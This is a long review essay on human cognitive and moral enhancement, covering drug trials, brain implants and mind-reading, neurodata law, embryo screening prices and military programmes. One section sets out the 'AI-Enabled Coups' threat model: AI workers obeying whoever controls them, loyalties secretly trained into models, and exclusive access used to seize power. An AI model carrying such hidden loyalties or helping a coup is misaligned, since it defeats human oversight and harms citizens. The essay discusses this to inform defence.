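Some philosophers doubt that cognitive and moral enhancement can be separated. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, Adam Carter and Emma Gordon think the two are interconnected. Thinking well seems to require some honesty and fairness towards people who disagree. But someone can reason carefully about how to poison people, so the overlap doesn't remove the danger that cognitively enhanced people could use their abilities to do harm.

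### What moral enhancement has achieved

Experiments so far have produced small, inconsistent effects. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men play a game in which they could hand money to a stranger who might not return it. Of those who inhaled the hormone oxytocin, 45% handed over the maximum, compared with 21% of those who inhaled a placebo. The result made oxytocin famous, but Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 men in 2020 and found no overall effect on trust. Other experiments suggested that oxytocin makes people favour their own group, which is nearly the opposite of what Persson and Savulescu want.

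Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues gave 36 white volunteers either a placebo or propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure. Those who took propranolol showed less unconscious racial bias on a computer test, but the attitudes they expressed openly didn't change. Molly Crockett and colleagues found that a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram made people less willing to say they would harm one person to save several. Many philosophers think saving the larger number is right, so whether that change counts as an improvement depends on one's moral theory.

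Nobody has shown that any treatment makes people less likely to commit mass murder, and it is hard to see how anyone could. If one person in 100,000 would attempt mass murder, a trial would need millions of volunteers to find out whether a drug halved that rate.

The people who most need moral enhancement would be the least likely to accept it. If 90% of the public took a perfect moral drug but only 20% of would-be attackers did, the number of attackers would fall by a fifth. This is one reason Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it is safe and effective. They admit that the techniques are not imminent and may arrive too late.

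A compulsory programme would also need people to design and run it. The Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) points out that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu believe, the designers would be deficient too. This objection isn't decisive, because flawed people have written good laws, but a bad change to everyone's character would be harder to reverse than a bad law.

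### Freedom and the "God machine"

Harris's deepest objection is that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as a very good person does now. Nobody thinks a kind woman lacks freedom because she couldn't bring herself to torture a child.

That answer works for someone who has come to care more about others, but less well for the "God machine" that Savulescu and Persson imagined later, a computer that would monitor everyone's brain and change the intentions of anyone about to do something terrible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that such a machine could make people unfree even if it never intervened, just as a slave with a gentle master is unfree because the master could interfere at any time. Sparrow also thinks that any technology for shaping behaviour is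 much more likely to do harm than good. A real God machine would need to be able to read and alter every citizen's thoughts, and a tyrant could use it just as easily against dissent.

### Reading brains without permission

Researchers have begun to use brain-computer interfaces to decode thoughts that people don't say aloud. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded, with up to 74% accuracy, sentences that people with speech implants only imagined saying. The implants also picked up some numbers that participants were silently counting. To protect private thoughts, the group had the decoder ignore inner speech until the user thought of a password.

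Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas used a brain scanner instead of an implant. After each volunteer had listened to 16 hours of stories, a program could work out the gist of a new story from the volunteer's brain activity. A program trained on one person produced nonsense when used on another, and volunteers could block the decoding by counting or thinking of something else. Secret police using this method would therefore need each suspect to cooperate for hours.

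However, a device can do harm even if it works badly. In 2008 an Indian court convicted a woman of murder partly because a brain test supposedly showed that she remembered the crime. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that such tests need the suspect's consent. In 2019 pupils at a Chinese primary school wore headbands that were supposed to measure their attention and report it to their teachers. Officials suspended the trial after it caused public anger. Children who believe that a teacher can tell when they stop paying attention may act differently even if the headband measures almost nothing.

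### Stimulation and attacks on implants

A device that stimulates the brain could be used to monitor people and also to change their desires. Around 1970 the psychiatrist Robert Heath, in New Orleans, tried to make a man heterosexual by stimulating a pleasure region of his brain. When Heath gave him a button that triggered the stimulation, the man pressed it up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the staff took it away. A government with the same aim today could use much safer hardware.

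Still, making someone feel pleasure or pain is far easier than making them believe something. Electrodes can't yet insert a political opinion, and a prison guard can already inflict pain without surgery. Brain stimulation would add most to existing methods of coercion if it could respond within moments to a forbidden thought, but that would require accurate mind-reading, which doesn't exist.

Attackers could also hack implants that people chose to have. The American vice-president Dick Cheney had the wireless function of his heart implant switched off in 2007 because his doctors feared an assassination attempt. In 2017 American regulators approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers after finding that an intruder might be able to change their settings, though they knew of no patient harmed this way. Brain implants carry the same kind of risk and hold more private data. A single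 flaw would expose more people if many used the same model.

### Whether implants could make a dictatorship permanent

Some people who study existential risk fear that brain-computer interfaces could let a totalitarian regime last forever. Dictatorships have usually fallen because of foreign enemies, popular revolts or plots among the elite. Nuclear weapons already deter invasion. If every citizen had an implant that detected disloyalty and punished or erased it, revolts and plots would end too. Free countries would still sometimes become dictatorships but would never recover, so eventually none would be free.

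One cautious estimate multiplies five guesses about this century:

- 70% that cheap implants able to read and alter thoughts become common;
- 30% that some government then uses them to control its people;
- 5% that such regimes spread across the world;
- 90% that they reach practically everyone;
- 90% that they last until humanity ends.

The product is about 0.85%. The economist Bryan Caplan had earlier estimated a 5% chance of a lasting world dictatorship over the next thousand years, or 0.5% a century. But he had already considered that brain scanning might help dictators, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much implants would add to the risk.

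The first guess seems much too high, because most of the population would need surgery or some equivalent, and the two-way link would have to be far beyond anything in present trials. Tang's results suggest that each brain stores complex thoughts in its own way, so a regime would have to train a separate decoder for each citizen. People might also learn to think disloyal thoughts in ways the decoder missed. With guesses of 20%, 10%, 1%, 90% and 50%, the combined probability is 0.009%, nearly a hundred times lower than before. There is little evidence for either set of numbers.

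Even perfect control of citizens wouldn't guarantee a permanent regime. Someone has to control the implants, and that person will eventually die or change their mind. Members of the ruling circle can still plot if they have no implants. If they do have them, whoever controls those implants holds all the power and has to choose a successor. A regime could outlast its founder, but it would last for ever only if every successor wanted the same thing.

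The argument is stronger without the claim that dictatorships would last "for ever", because it would be a disaster even if they only became much harder to end. Suppose that in each generation 10% of free countries become dictatorships and 10% of dictatorships become free. In the long run, about half of all countries will be free. If implants cut the share of dictatorships that become free to 1%, only about 9% of countries will be free.

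A regime could get much of the same benefit sooner from AI than from brain implants. Software that monitors cameras, phones and bank accounts can find most dissidents without surgery. By the time implants could do better, AI might already have kept the regime in power or helped bring it down.

Reliable mind-reading could also protect free countries. Leaders might use a brain-based lie detector to prove that they weren't secretly building a forbidden AI, which would make a treaty banning it much easier to enforce. Officers who controlled dangerous weapons could show that they meant to obey the constitution. But people would have to trust whoever built and checked the detectors, and a government that could make its generals take the test might soon force it on other people, such as journalists.

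### Protecting neural data

In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can base national policy on. Private investment in the field grew by 700% between 2014 and 2021, according to Smedley (2025). An international standard makes sense because, as the UK National Commission for UNESCO notes, companies trade neurotechnology devices across borders and brain data can travel round the world in milliseconds.

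Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* describes the framework's recommendations. People should be free to refuse neurotechnology or stop using it at any time. Governments should prevent its use for social control or surveillance, ban marketing to people while they sleep, and restrict the use of brain data to nudge people's choices. They should also prohibit any direct or indirect pressure to accept an enhancement. That last rule would protect an employee whose boss wanted the whole office to have implants, but it would be hard to apply if workers felt they needed implants to compete.

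Countries don't have to follow any of this. But lawyers at Covington note in their summary that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act, so binding rules may come later. The Canada, Germany and UK National Commissions for UNESCO (2026) also name coercion and military use among the risks.

A few places have gone further and passed laws.

| Place | Year passed | Protection | Limit |
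|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 2021 | The constitution protects brain activity and information from it | Broad wording that courts must interpret |
| Colorado | 2024 | Companies need consent to process neural data | Covers only data used to identify people |
| California | 2024 | Consumers can limit how companies use it | Excludes guesses about the brain from other data |
| Montana | 2025 | Consent rules similar to those for genetic data | Aimed mainly at companies that serve consumers |
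| Connecticut | 2025 | Neural data counts as sensitive | Covers only the brain and spinal cord |

Chile's Supreme Court applied the country's protection in 2023, when it ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-reading headsets, to delete the data the company had collected from a former senator. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group, reviewed the policies of 30 companies that sold such devices and found that 29 appeared to have access to their customers' brain data without any meaningful limit.

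The American laws mostly restrict businesses, so they do little to stop a government from misusing implants. UNESCO's guidance addresses governments, but a dictator could ignore it. Engineers could make misuse harder by building implants that process signals inside the device, can't stimulate the brain unless the treatment requires it, and have an off switch that only the user controls. A regime could still order its own implants without these protections, but it would have to persuade or force people to have new surgery.

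## Who would gain power

Enhancement could shift power even if nobody misuses an implant. If only some families or countries could make their people smarter, they might gain a lasting lead over everyone else. For the next few decades, though, whoever controls AI has far more power to gain than whoever controls enhancement, because an AI company can copy its AI workers in minutes and decide which orders they should refuse.

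### Being ahead and being better off

In *Human Genetic Enhancements*, Bostrom (2003) distinguished positional benefits, which help people only if others lack them, from intrinsic benefits, which are worth having whatever anyone else has. Height is largely positional. Tall men tend to earn more, but if every man grew ten centimetres, none would gain an advantage over the others. Good health is mostly intrinsic, and it also helps other people by making them less likely to catch diseases.

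Higher intelligence helps people compete with others, and it also helps them do work that benefits others. Suppose a university admits the tenth of applicants with the highest IQs. If one applicant gains 6 points, roughly what parents can expect from choosing the best of ten embryos, that applicant's chance of admission rises from 10% to 19%. If every applicant gains 6 points, the chance goes back to 10%. But the students are all slightly better at medicine or engineering, which helps other people throughout the students' careers.

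Each family would do better by paying for a purely positional enhancement, one that helps a child only by putting them ahead of others, but once every family had paid, none would be ahead. At $50,000 a child, enhancing all 3.6 million children born in the United States each year would cost $180 billion a year.

Sparrow's *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015) describes a version of the trap that never ends. If enhancements keep improving, each cohort of enhanced people will lose out to the next, and someone could be obsolete by their early twenties. Sparrow thinks people might rationally prefer to do without many such enhancements. Obsolescence would be hardest on people with genetic enhancements, who can't exchange their genes for a newer set. But this is a distant worry while the gains are small. Siblings' IQs differ with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. According to a participant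 in the discussion under *The practical guide to superbabies*, Herasight's score reduces the uncertainty about an embryo's IQ only to about 9.3 points, so luck still matters much more than the year an embryo was tested.

### What it costs and who wants it

Americans who can afford it may already choose embryos by predicted IQ. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) puts the price at up to $50,000, plus thousands more for the fertility treatment. According to an online discussion, $50,000 is Herasight's standard price, and a version that covers only health costs $20,000. Nucleus charged $5,999 when it launched its embryo service in 2025, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, which questions whether the science supports the company's promises. Orchid Health lists $2,500 per embryo. GenEmbryomics (2026) has announced a test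 with Genomic Prediction that reads an embryo's genome for less than $500.

| Test | Price for ten embryos | Predicts IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Herasight, standard | about $50,000 | Yes |
| Orchid | $25,000 | No |
| Herasight, health only | about $20,000 | No |
| Nucleus, at launch | $5,999 | Yes |
| GenEmbryomics and Genomic Prediction | under $5,000 | No, and its disease scores are still in development |

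Reading the DNA doesn't account for the high price of intelligence screening. One commenter objects that Herasight could add an IQ score to the cheaper product at almost no cost, and that withholding the score sets a bad precedent for a technology that should reach everyone.

Fertility treatment will be harder to make cheap. A single cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars in the United States, and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, doesn't cover it (Live Science, 2026). Another commenter found a Czech clinic that charges about €3,300. Even at a lower price, the woman still has to go through hormone injections and egg collection.

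So far the companies have scored embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and NPR reports that dozens or possibly hundreds of babies have been born as a result. Even 300 such births in a single year would be about one in 12,000 American births.

Many more people approve of polygenic embryo screening than would consider fertility treatment to get it. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 1,400 American adults. Overall, 72% approved of the screening, but only 37% approved of it for intelligence, compared with 79% for heart disease. While 82% would be at least slightly interested if they were already having fertility treatment, only 30% would consider having the treatment just to get the screening. Those with some interest would pay a median of $1,000, a fiftieth of Herasight's standard price.

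These answers may also be first reactions, as the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* cautions. Furrer's group asked some people in a second, smaller sample to rate a list of possible harms before giving their opinion, and those people were less likely to approve.

*Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* (Haining, Toh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which people imagined they were already having fertility treatment and could use safe, free screening to raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 university from 3% to 5%. Of the respondents, 58% said they would be more likely than not to use it, compared with 38% in an earlier American survey. Respondents from households earning at least S$10,000 a month put their likelihood of using it at 65% on average, and those from poorer households at 54%. Price can't explain this difference because the imagined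 screening was free, so a government that paid for screening might narrow the gap between rich and poor without closing it.

In Singapore, however, Malay respondents gave the highest average likelihood of using screening, at 70%, compared with 57% for Chinese and 40% for Indian respondents. Haining and colleagues suggest that Malays, who often lose out in competition for university places and jobs, may see screening as a way to improve their children's prospects.

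Nobody can yet buy a brain implant for enhancement. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that Neuralink expected to spend about $10,500 on each operation and planned to charge insurers around $40,000. An insurer would have little reason to pay that for a healthy customer, so the first buyers would probably have to be rich.

### Whether an enhanced elite would last

People who fear a hereditary upper class reason roughly as follows:

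1. Rich families will enhance their children first.
2. Those children will earn more, so they can afford better enhancements for their own children.
3. They will tend to marry each other and keep the advantage in the group.
4. The group will use its influence to keep the technology scarce.
5. So its lead will grow with every generation.

The third step can be put into numbers. Suppose enhanced families gain 6 points in every generation by selecting embryos, while everyone else gains nothing. Children inherit on average half of each parent's genetic advantage. If *g* is the group's lead in one generation and *w* is the share of its members who marry within the group, the lead in the next generation is

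(1 + *w*)*g*/2 + 6.

| Share marrying within the group | Lead after one generation | After five generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 11.6 | 12 |
| Half | 6 | 18.3 | 24 |
| All | 6 | 30 | None in this model |

Five generations take about 150 years, and the gains would shrink as the group used up the genetic variation it could select from. The assumption that everyone else goes without screening for that long is more doubtful. If the public gets the same screening one generation later, and half of the group marries within it, the lead shrinks by a quarter each generation, from 6 points to 4.5 and then 3.4. A lasting elite would therefore need to keep others out for a very long time.

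The size of the gain also matters. If 1% of a population gained 6 IQ points, that group would make up only about 3% of the people with IQs above 145. With a gain of 30 points, it would make up 54%. A small group with large gains could therefore make up most of a country's best scientists and lawyers within one generation, before prices fell enough for others to benefit.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan is more hopeful. He argues that enhancement can also benefit people who aren't enhanced, because more productive people make discoveries and products that others use, and that critics overlook this. Some abilities also become more valuable as they spread. Being able to read, for example, is more useful when other people can write. Buchanan expects many enhancements to spread as mobile phones did, which began as luxuries for the rich and now reach most of the world's poor.

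Fertility treatment is a less encouraging precedent, because access has depended more on who pays than on how long the technology has existed. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and nearly fifty years later a cycle in the United States still costs more than many families could save in a year. In Denmark, about one child in ten is conceived with some kind of fertility treatment, largely because the state pays for several attempts. In the United States, IVF accounts for under 3% of births.

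Buchanan doesn't assume that markets alone will spread inventions widely. With Tony Cole and Robert Keohane, he proposed an international institution that would reward inventors for spreading their products and, if that failed, could license the inventions to other makers.

Governments might also pay for treatment out of self-interest, because it could raise tax revenue. Suppose a worker earns $2 million over a lifetime, each IQ point adds 1%, and a quarter of the extra income goes in tax. A gain of six points would then bring the treasury $30,000. Most of that money would arrive decades later, and discounted at 3% a year over 40 years, it is worth about $9,000 today. Treatment at the Czech price, plus tests on ten embryos at $500 each, would cost nearly the same. This would be a marginal investment, but it would become a good one if the scores improved or treatment got cheaper.

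Benson-Tilsen wants wide access to enhancement mainly so that a privileged few can't escape society's rules. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he accepts that early development will be expensive, and expects equal access only in the medium term. He also warns that people left out could lose faith that they have any say in the future and stop trying to influence it, and that lower prices might come too late to prevent this. Even a perfectly fair genetic programme would leave adults out, because it could help only their children.

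### Enhanced people and AI workers

A ruler or company that wants power needs people to do the work, and people can say no. Enhanced people would still be able to refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why it could matter a great deal if AI did the work instead. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Even dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers.
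2. Those people can refuse, which makes it hard to seize power and hard to keep it.
3. Advanced AI could do their work.
4. Whoever controls the AI may be able to decide whom it obeys.
5. So a very small group could take over a country, even an established democracy.

Soldiers have sometimes stopped coups by refusing orders. In August 1991 the Soviet Union's elite Alpha Group declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers at the parliament were slow to act, and lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down within hours.

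Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people to do their jobs, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing or raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the plotters had enhanced helpers who each did the work of ten, they would need only 100 people, and the chance would be 37%. With 1,000 copies of one AI model that all responded alike, it would be 99%. In this example, enhancement makes the coup easier by reducing the number of helpers, but AI copies make it easier still because their responses aren't independent.

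A regime could try to raise enhanced children to be loyal. The Ottoman Empire took Christian boys from their families and trained them as Janissaries, an elite corps meant to be loyal to the sultan. In 1622 the Janissaries overthrew Sultan Osman II, who was then murdered in prison. Enhanced soldiers might be just as hard to keep obedient, and they might be better at planning a coup.

| | Enhanced people | AI workers |
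|---|---|---|
| Time needed to double their number | Two decades or more | Weeks or months, if enough chips are available |
| Owner | Nobody | Whoever owns or runs the system |
| Who shapes their aims | Parents, teachers and the people themselves | Mainly the developer, with imperfect results |
| If they object to an order | They can resign, strike or tell a journalist | The developer can retrain or replace them |

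Anthropic reported in 2026 that it was running roughly 30,000 AI agents at once. If they all worked day and night, they would put in as many hours as about 126,000 people on a 40-hour week, though an agent's hour is often worth much less than a skilled person's. By contrast, a programme to produce 30,000 enhanced adults would take more than 20 years. At over $200,000 a child, their upbringing alone would cost more than $6 billion. By the time the children grew up, the agents would be many generations out of date, and their successors could be far more numerous.

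AI systems can refuse orders too, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to train them to refuse to help with coups. They discuss three main dangers: the head of a company or government might make AI workers openly loyal to himself, someone might train a hidden loyalty into them, or a few people might keep the most capable systems for their own use. So they also recommend independent checks for hidden loyalties, and rules that stop any one person from getting exclusive access. A good rule against coups would cover every copy of a model, but a person with enough control over the company could also remove it from all of them at once.

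The best political argument for enhancing people instead of relying on AI is that a thousand very able people could each obstruct a would-be dictator, provided they didn't all belong to the same faction. But they would have much less power to do so if AI had already made their work unnecessary, as in the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### People who own both technologies

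Two of the most prominent people in AI also have companies working on brain interfaces. Musk has Neuralink as well as xAI, and Altman has Merge Labs as well as OpenAI. Altman has also invested in Preventive, the embryo-editing company, so he has an interest in three of the technologies that might change who holds power.

Both men's businesses could also benefit from people's fear of falling behind machines. A company that sells powerful AI makes people more anxious about keeping up, and a company that sells implants offers them a way to do it. The public therefore has reason to check claims about merging with AI carefully, though a financial interest doesn't make those claims false.

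Common ownership could also tie customers to one supplier. If an implant worked properly only with its maker's AI, the maker could raise the price, change what the AI recommends or withdraw the service, and the customer could leave only by having another operation. Such dependence can go badly even without AI. The American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, which left more than 350 people with devices that nobody would repair or upgrade. A rule that let users connect an implant to any company's AI would remove much of this danger.

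None of this shows that Musk or Altman intends to control anyone through an implant, or that either could. Only a small number of patients have received Neuralink's implants so far, while the two men's AI companies have huge numbers of users. If either man gained political power from his businesses in the next few years, it would come almost entirely from AI, so a regulator who forced him to sell his brain-interface company would barely reduce it. That could change if implants became common and people came to depend on them at work.

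"Owner" is also imprecise. Altman held no direct stake in OpenAI when it restructured in 2025, yet he had more influence over its models than nearly all of its shareholders. The coups that Davidson and colleagues describe depend on who can give the AI instructions and change its training, and a chief executive can do both without owning a share.

### What governments are building

In 2021 Britain's Ministry of Defence and the German armed forces' planning office published *Human Augmentation*, a study of what enhancement might mean for war. It treats the person as a platform, like a ship or an aircraft, that an army could upgrade with equipment, drugs, implants or genetic changes. *Human Augmentation* argues that future wars would favour whoever combined people and machines best, and that countries that held back might lose influence to those that didn't. It describes gene editing and brain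 interfaces as potentially the most powerful methods but less mature than wearable sensors and exoskeletons, an assessment that still looks right five years later.

China has the clearest industrial policy for brain-computer interfaces. In the summer of 2025 seven government bodies published a plan that called for breakthroughs in the main technologies by 2027 and for two or three globally influential companies by 2030. Much of the plan concerns medicine, but it also encourages devices that monitor workers in dangerous jobs such as mining. Hubei province had already set a fee of 6,552 yuan, about $900, for implanting an interface, excluding the device. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership named the interfaces among the industries to promote from 2026 to 2030, alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

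Wide use of medical implants would give Chinese companies experience and data that they could later apply to enhancement. But the plan sets no target for making healthy people smarter. In August 2025 the government also published an "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. China is evidently pursuing both technologies but expects AI to spread through the economy much sooner.

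Military programmes more openly target healthy people. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, chose six teams to develop brain interfaces that able-bodied soldiers could use without surgery, perhaps to control groups of drones. It wanted devices that could read from and write to 16 separate spots in a tiny volume of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds. One team, led by Rice University, could receive up to $18 million. Companies spend that much on data centres in about ten minutes, at a rate of a trillion dollars a year. No army has announced that it gives soldiers such a device.

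France's defence ethics committee approved research on enhanced soldiers in 2020, including implants, but opposed changes that would threaten a soldier's free will or return to civilian life. That year John Ratcliffe, then the American director of national intelligence, claimed without publishing evidence that China had tested soldiers in the hope of giving them "biologically enhanced capabilities". There is no public evidence of soldiers with strong intelligence amplification, though armies may keep such work secret.

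The enhancements that armed forces actually use are more ordinary, such as the stimulants pilots have long taken to stay awake on long missions. These can help a pilot avoid a crash at the end of a 20-hour flight, but they don't help his country design better weapons or outthink a rival government.

### Whether one state's programme would make rivals hurry

Benson-Tilsen worries that a state might rush to build AGI because a rival was enhancing its people and keeping the method to itself. This would happen only if the state noticed the rival's programme, expected it to work, thought the enhanced people would matter before AGI arrived, and concluded that faster AI was the best response.

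Early cases give limited evidence of how governments respond to human enhancement. Around 2012 the Chinese genetics company BGI began studying the DNA of people with exceptionally high IQs, and Western newspapers and magazines published alarming stories about a plan to breed geniuses. The project produced little, and there is no sign that it affected any government's AI policy. When He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, China punished him and tightened its laws, and other governments mostly condemned the experiment instead of trying to match it.

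In 2025, an American commission on biotechnology and national security warned that China was pulling ahead in biotechnology, and recommended that the United States spend at least $15 billion on the field over five years in response. None of these cases involved a programme that was close to working, so they are only weak evidence about how governments would react to one that was.

Timing may explain why nobody has hurried AI development for this reason. Suppose a rival's first enhanced researchers will start work in 25 years. A government that expects AGI in eight years doesn't need to hurry to have it before then. It already has plenty of other reasons to race, including the fear that the rival will build AGI first.

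Now suppose that a treaty would delay AGI for 40 years. The rival's enhanced researchers would arrive 15 years before the treaty ended, and the other government might break it to avoid facing them without AGI. Benson-Tilsen's worry therefore applies most to the long halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. An implant that quickly made adults much smarter could create the same pressure sooner, because a government could then fear being overtaken within a few years.

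Sharing the technology would remove much of the motive, and a treaty on AI could include a promise to share it. But the promise might be hard to trust, because a country could share its embryo scores and keep its best editing methods secret, and the difference might not show until the children were at school.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* mentions two further ways that enhancement could damage cooperation. Governments that ignore international pressure over enhancement may be the ones most willing to ignore limits on AI. A bitter quarrel over enhancement could also use up the goodwill and attention that governments need to negotiate those limits. Germline editing, which many countries consider a crime, could plausibly cause such a quarrel.

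### What the law allows

Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the laws and guidelines of 106 countries in 2020. Of the 96 with relevant policies, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, though five of those had possible exceptions. None clearly allowed it. Rules on choosing embryos vary much more between countries. No leading AI country requires a company to get a licence before training a powerful model.

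| | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Choosing embryos by predicted IQ | Training a powerful AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress stops regulators from considering applications | Legal, with no federal rule on which traits parents may choose | No licence; California makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| United Kingdom | A crime | Clinics may not do it | No licence |
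| Singapore | Not allowed | Not allowed | No licence; voluntary guidance |
| China | A crime since 2021 | Strict limits on fertility clinics, though there is evidence that some have used polygenic scores | No licence; the state reviews many services before public release |

The European Union has gone further than most in regulating AI. Since August 2025 it has required companies to document their general-purpose models and to assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful ones, but companies can do this while they train the models. In Britain, a company needs nobody's permission to train a more capable model than any before it, while a doctor who implants an edited embryo commits a crime, even though that experiment directly endangers only one child and its mother.

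There are good reasons to be strict about embryos, since the future child can't agree to the experiment and an error could pass to later generations. But people who never agreed to the building of superintelligence would also suffer if it went wrong, so consent alone doesn't justify treating AI more leniently. The difference in treatment has more to do with history, because doctors already worked under detailed rules when gene editing arrived, while software companies were used to releasing a product first and correcting it later.

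The bans also affect rich and poor differently. Haining and colleagues warn that where screening is illegal, people may travel abroad for it, and only the affluent will be able to afford the trip. Some may not have to travel. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that British patients were using data-protection law to obtain their embryos' genetic data from clinics and sending it to Herasight for ranking. Herasight says in *ImputePGTA* that it can reconstruct an embryo's genome by combining the parents' DNA with data from a routine clinic test. If the method works as well as the company claims, a national ban on intelligence screening will mostly stop people who haven't heard of the service or can't pay for it.

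Editing is much easier to control, because someone has to alter the embryo in a laboratory. Companies have nevertheless looked for more permissive countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. A commenter under Benson-Tilsen's second essay suggests Singapore or Costa Rica for a large programme, because a small country might be lenient with a big investor. Neither looks promising, since Singapore allows neither IQ screening nor embryo editing, and Costa Rica banned IVF until 2015, three years after an international court ruled against the ban.

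Brain implants fall between these extremes. Once American regulators approve a device for patients, doctors are allowed to use it for other purposes, so a healthy person could eventually find a willing surgeon, but there is no comparable route for germline editing.

Overall, the law considerably favours AI over enhancement. Among the genetic methods, it favours embryo selection over editing, although editing might eventually offer much larger gains. Yudkowsky and Soares would have the law favour enhancement over AI. Legalising embryo editing wouldn't achieve that by itself, because the technique isn't ready, so most of the change would have to come from stricter limits on AI.
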